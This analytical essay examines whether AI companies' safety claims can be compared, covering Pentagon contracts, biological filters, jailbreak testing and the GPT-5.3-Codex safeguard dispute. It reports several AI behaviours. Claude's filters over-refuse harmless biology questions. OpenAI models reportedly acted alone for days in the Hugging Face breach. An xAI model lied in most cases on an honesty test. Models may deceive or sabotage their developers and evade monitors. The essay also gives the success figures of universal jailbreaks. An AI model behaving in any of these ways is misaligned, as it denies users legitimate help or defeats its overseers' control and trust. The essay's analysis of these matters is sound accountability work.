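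Dates can sometimes disprove a claim that one company led others to adopt a practice. Google's text watermark came two years before Anthropic's, so crediting Anthropic with the spread of text watermarks would get the order backwards. But if a rival adopts a practice after Anthropic does, it may have copied Anthropic, already been planning the practice, or responded to something that affected both companies.

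Safety frameworks are the best example of a race to the top, but METR's history of them shows how hard it is to tell whether other companies were following Anthropic. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. There were three by August 2024 and twelve by December 2025. However, METR had proposed the idea earlier in 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks. Four more joined later. All twelve companies on METR's list had signed that pledge, and nine of them published only after it.

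The pledge explains this pattern at least as well as imitation of Anthropic does. Companies that already intended to publish may have been readier to sign, so the pledge may have had less effect than it appears to. Anthropic's example may also have influenced companies indirectly, by helping persuade governments to ask for frameworks. Eight of the twenty signatories still had no published framework in December 2025, despite both the pledge and Anthropic's example.

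In a more recent example, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. The timing is consistent with imitation, but both companies were also under pressure after incidents with their own models, and the White House agreement called for similar steps across the industry. The case for imitation would be stronger if OpenAI's staff said, or its internal records showed, that Anthropic's announcement had prompted the decision.

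The ban on Chinese-controlled customers is a cleaner test, because it was public and no law or pledge required other companies to follow. If Amodei is right that Anthropic was "still" the only one in October 2026, then no other company had followed its example in thirteen months, which counts against the race to the top. The ban costs Anthropic revenue, and rivals can gain the customers it turns away by not copying it.

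His reply to Calvin includes another case of this, in which a visible precaution gave rivals a selling point. Anthropic's biological filters are so strict that they block many harmless requests, and Amodei says competitors sometimes "sell against us" by advertising more permissive models. thezvi also questions the recruits' testimony. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so they may give other employers an exaggerated idea of how much those practices matter in hiring. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

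A fairer test would list everything Anthropic did first, including the practices nobody copied, and record when each rival adopted each one. Choosing only examples that spread will always make it look as if practices spread. If Anthropic's example matters, rivals should have adopted its practices sooner than similar ones Anthropic never adopted, even where no government was asking for them. The test would also need to account for the timing of new laws. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts certain overseas data centres from selling large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It doesn't cover the sale of AI models, but some experts want controls on those too. If Congress or the Commerce Department imposed them, every US developer would adopt something like Anthropic's ban within months, and the adoption dates would look the same as if its rivals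 had chosen to copy it.

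## Whether two companies' safeguards are comparable

Even a complete and accurate inventory of two companies' safeguards may not show whose app is safer. Suppose company A runs three filters against biological misuse in its chat app, each of which would stop half of dangerous requests on its own, while company B runs one filter that stops 97 per cent. If A's filters make their mistakes independently, together they stop 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875). If the same disguise fools all three, they stop only 50 per cent. B's app is safer in both cases, even though A has more safeguards.

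Two companies can also get the same protection from different measures. B might remove dangerous material from its training data, while A leaves it in and filters the answers. An inventory that lists filters and data removal separately would show each company lacking something the other has. The words "comparable" and "equivalent" in the companies' rival clauses don't settle how to weigh these measures against each other.

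### OpenAI's contract and Anthropic's

In late February 2026, the US government cancelled its deals with Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful use" (Fortune, 2026), but Anthropic had refused to give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February and wrote the next day that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's".

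OpenAI ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said it would enforce these limits by running the models only in the cloud, controlling the filters and other protections around them, and keeping OpenAI staff with security clearances involved. It said the contract and existing law would add further protection.

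OpenAI prohibited three uses and Anthropic two, but the prohibitions differ in scope. In OpenAI's published contract excerpt, the ban on directing autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, Anthropic wanted explicit bans that would hold even if the government considered a use legal. OpenAI replied that autonomous weapons would need models running on the device, which its cloud-only deployment rules out. It also wrote that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. The excerpt gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but nothing in it ties the contract to the current versions of the surveillance laws.

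OpenAI's phrase "any previous agreement" probably covers very few contracts. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed against the government on 9 March 2026, Claude is reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Comparing the two companies' terms is still hard, because neither has published its full contract. OpenAI was more cautious further down its post, where it wrote "based on what we know" and compared its terms with "Anthropic's original contract". *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, distinguishes that contract from the revised one that the Pentagon offered and Anthropic rejected.

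Most of what is known about Anthropic's terms comes from Anthropic. Sriram, summarising the lawsuit, reports that the company built a special version of Claude, called Claude Gov, and loosened many of its standard restrictions for national security work. PPC Land adds that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about classified documents or military operations. This partly supports OpenAI's complaint that other labs had "reduced" their guardrails, if Anthropic was one of the labs it meant.

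Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out to Fortune that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and that analysing enough of it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's original contract did not rule this out because it mentioned only "private information". On 2 March OpenAI added language against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired data, and presented the change as a clarification. Anyone quoting the claim of 28 February should know that it described the earlier text, and that the new one bars only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance.

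OpenAI also announced that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a further agreement. That promise isn't in the contract clauses OpenAI published, and The Intercept (2026) noted that outsiders couldn't tell whether the contract made it binding. When a member of the public pressed Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, she replied that she didn't agree she was "obligated to share contract language".

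Amodei answered in a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff. He called OpenAI's messaging "straight up lies", according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Calls OpenAI’s Military Messaging ‘Straight Up Lies’*, and "mendacious", according to TechRadar. He also called the deal "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Amodei couldn't have measured that percentage without seeing how OpenAI's filters performed on a classified network.

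| OpenAI's claim | What outsiders could see | Could they check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three prohibited uses, one more than Anthropic | Both companies' statements | Yes, as a count |
| The contract bars domestic surveillance | Excerpts from before and after 2 March | Only the published wording |
| Intelligence agencies are excluded | Statements by OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI runs its own filters, with cleared staff involved | OpenAI's description | No |
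| Other labs reduced their guardrails | Anthropic's account of Claude Gov | Partly, for one lab |
| Better guarantees than Anthropic's contract | Excerpts on one side, a lawsuit on the other | No |

In September, The Intercept reported on a version of OpenAI's contract that the government had released under freedom-of-information law. That version included a request for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon said it was a draft and that the final contract had no such wording, but both had signed a form on 6 February in which they seemed to accept that version. A Pentagon lawyer confirmed the document, then withdrew the confirmation, according to TechRadar. The executed contract would settle the dispute, but large parts of the updated agreement are redacted. The Intercept was also waiting for the equivalent documents from other contractors, so an outsider may eventually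 be able to compare the wording. Judging the filters would still take an audit, probably at one of the higher assurance levels.

### Filters against biological weapons

Biological safeguards should be easier to compare, because several companies say they use the same kind of measure against the same threat. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* compared what four of them had disclosed about how they blocked dangerous answers and protected their model files from theft. He assessed protection against theft on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from SL1 to SL5, and thought SL3 was right for the models of the time.

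| Company | Blocking dangerous answers | Protecting the model files |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reasonable plan built on filters, with decent evidence that they were robust | Claimed to stop most attackers, but excluded many insiders |
| OpenAI | Similar, though Anthropic's was stronger | Called the risk "sufficiently minimized"; he guessed slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | Claimed SL2, which he believed but thought too low |
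| xAI | Claimed to have "filters" without explaining them | Claimed to stop non-state attackers, which he found very implausible |

He also tried to test xAI's claim that its model answered almost no harmful requests even without filters, and noted that the model didn't refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. He acknowledged that xAI might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose.

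Stein-Perlman's first column mostly ranks companies by how much they disclose. According to him, Google DeepMind used filters, but its report didn't mention that they blocked dangerous answers. He also warned that it was unclear whether some companies kept their protections on all the time. Anthropic, which had published the best evidence, disclosed a year later that its filters weren't running on its contractors' platforms at the time of his warning.

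The disclosures of 2026 don't make the comparison much easier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is the safety report for a coding model released in February. OpenAI treated the model as High risk in biology and applied the same safeguards as for the rest of the GPT-5 family, but the report's detailed safeguard test results concern cyberattacks, so a reader interested in biology has to go back to earlier reports. The same month, Google updated its Deep Think model, and thezvi complained in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that it had done so without discussing safety. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google said that its tests of an older model applied and that it had run additional ones. xAI didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, where it might have explained what its filters do.

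Amodei also makes a comparison when he complains, in the reply to Calvin that thezvi reprinted, that rivals advertise "more permissive bio capabilities". Anthropic's safeguards do cause false alarms. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post described Claude cutting off a reply about a fictional galactic empire, apparently because the story mentioned genetic engineering.

A single advertisement would confirm that a rival markets its models as more permissive, though Amodei cited none. To check whether they are, a tester could send the same few hundred harmless biology questions to both companies' models and count the refusals. Neither the advertisement nor a lower refusal count would show that the rival is less safe, because a better filter also blocks fewer harmless questions.

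Suppose testers send companies A and B the same 10,000 biology questions, 10 of them dangerous. A stops all 10, along with 900 harmless ones. B stops 9 dangerous questions and only 90 harmless ones. B is more permissive, but A's filter may be no better at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones. The testers could find out by having A loosen its filter until it, too, stops 90 harmless questions. If it still catches 9 of the dangerous ones, the companies have equally good filters and have chosen different settings. If it catches only 6, B has the better filter. The testers would need A's cooperation to adjust its filter, and they would need to be vetted to handle the dangerous questions.

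OpenAI reports that, on a deliberately difficult set of tests, its cyberattack monitor caught 88.8 per cent of the dangerous answers, but only 24.1 per cent of the answers it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI had set the monitor to catch as much as possible. A rival could quote the first figure to argue that the monitor is strong, or the second to argue that it is imprecise, so a fair comparison needs both.

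### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity. Days after its release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of omitting a safeguard that its own framework required. The accusation carried legal weight because of California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

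The missing safeguard was protection against a misaligned model, one that deceives its developers, sabotages their work or hides its abilities. OpenAI's framework has a table that lists the risk at each level in one column and the required safeguards in another. For High cybersecurity risk, the safeguards column unconditionally requires this protection before large-scale use inside the company. The risk column describes models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction.

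OpenAI replied that the condition in the risk column was meant to apply to the safeguard too, called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. It concluded that the safeguard wasn't required because it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Calvin, thezvi and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler all found the wording clear. But Stein-Perlman, who is no defender of the company, had written in August 2025, well before the dispute, that the trigger for these safeguards was ambiguous. That is good evidence that OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity, though it could have fixed the wording before the release.

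The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required, but hardly disagreed about what safeguards OpenAI had. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring worked after the fact, so it couldn't prevent harm and wouldn't meet the standard for a formal safeguards report. A critic could therefore say "OpenAI lacked the required safeguard" and OpenAI could say "we complied with our framework" while both agreed on what OpenAI was running.

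OpenAI also had no reliable test for whether the model could work alone for long periods, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the field in completing tasks by itself. thezvi argued that if OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, it should have assumed the model had it. OpenAI had done this for cyberattacks, treating the model as High risk because it couldn't rule out that level of risk. This argument works even under OpenAI's reading of the framework, and it is harder to answer than the one about the wording.

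A checker can separate these questions by restating the claim without the disputed word. For example, they could use logs to confirm or refute the claim that "in February 2026, OpenAI had no system that could stop a misaligned model in real time during internal use." Whether OpenAI's framework required such a system depends on how one reads a table.

The dispute returned in July, after the Hugging Face breach. The founder of the Midas Project told Nolan that the OpenAI models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, since they had reportedly worked alone for days, and asked where the safeguards were. Those models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the breach doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

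xAI's framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released a model that scored 71.9 per cent for lying. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was made for coding.

### Testable claims and mere praise

US law on comparative advertising makes a similar distinction. Under the federal Lanham Act of 1946, a company can sue a competitor whose advertising makes a false or misleading statement of fact about either company's products. Courts don't punish puffery, which is praise too vague to prove or disprove.

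The line between puffery and a statement of fact depends on context. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan was puffery by itself but became a statement of fact once Papa John's used it in ads comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the statement influenced customers.

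OpenAI's phrase "more responsible safeguards" looks like puffery. Its statement that the models run only in the cloud is a factual claim that someone could disprove. "More guardrails" falls between the two. There is no agreed way to count guardrails, but OpenAI named a rival and followed the phrase with a list of specific measures, much as Papa John's did. Adding "we think" to the claim wouldn't automatically protect it.

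Anthropic would face other obstacles in a lawsuit. A court would have to decide whether a post about a government contract was advertising. The Pentagon, as the customer, could read both contracts and was unlikely to be misled. Ordinary users couldn't, and they seem to care about the deal, since TechRadar reported that many people uninstalled ChatGPT after it. Suing would also let Anthropic demand OpenAI's contract as evidence, subject to the rules on classified material, so it is one of the few ways a company could force a rival to disclose its records.

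No court seems to have applied this law to one AI company's claim about another's safeguards. The closest official action came in December 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, acted against IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, for claiming without adequate evidence that its own software was free of racial and gender bias.

### Making a fair comparison

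Two companies' safeguards can be compared fairly only if their strength is measured the same way. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports two tests that give very different impressions of nearly the same safeguard. Both involved universal jailbreaks, which get past the protections on a whole set of forbidden requests. In one test, testers spent 1,375 hours and found six that worked on every request in the set, or one for every 229 hours. In the other, the UK AI Security Institute, also testing with the monitor switched on, built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on about 78 per cent of a set of forbidden requests when the testers could try each one up to 200 times.

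If OpenAI published only the first figure and a rival published only the second, the rival's safeguard would look more than 20 times weaker, even if the two safeguards were identical. OpenAI noticed that skilled teams found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled teams reported none. Hours of testing are therefore a poor way to compare safeguards unless the same testers attack both products with the same requests and the same number of tries.

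Safeguards also need to be compared against one kind of attacker at a time. Suppose A's filter stops 99 of 100 plain requests for help with a pathogen and 30 of 100 disguised ones, while B's stops 97 and 40. A's filter is stronger against a careless novice but weaker against a patient attacker. An average would hide this, and the company publishing it could choose weights that favor its own filter. Companies that follow the UK institute's principles state which attackers their safeguards are meant to stop, so a checker could see whether two companies are trying to stop the same ones.

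A comparison of safeguards needs both products to be on the same deployment surface, with the same kind of account. OpenAI's rules for suspending or restricting users vary between its products, and it gives vetted security workers more freedom than other customers. A competitor that tested a vetted security worker's account against its own consumer app would mostly be measuring the difference between the two groups of customers.

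The test dates have to match as well. OpenAI ran its jailbreak exercises on earlier models than the one it released, changed the monitor's settings several times during them, and later updated its rules on what counted as dangerous. It expected these changes to have little effect on the results. But if a rival's figures from six months later look worse, the cause could be better attacks rather than a worse filter.

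The same conditions would work for contracts, although a contract has no blocking rate. A lawyer who could read both agreements could list specific uses, such as searching location data bought from a broker for people who attended a protest, and mark whether each contract forbids them. For OpenAI, the answer in that example seems to depend on the date, because the 28 February text didn't mention purchased data and the 2 March text did. For Anthropic, it would depend on how its contract defines mass surveillance, which the company hasn't published.
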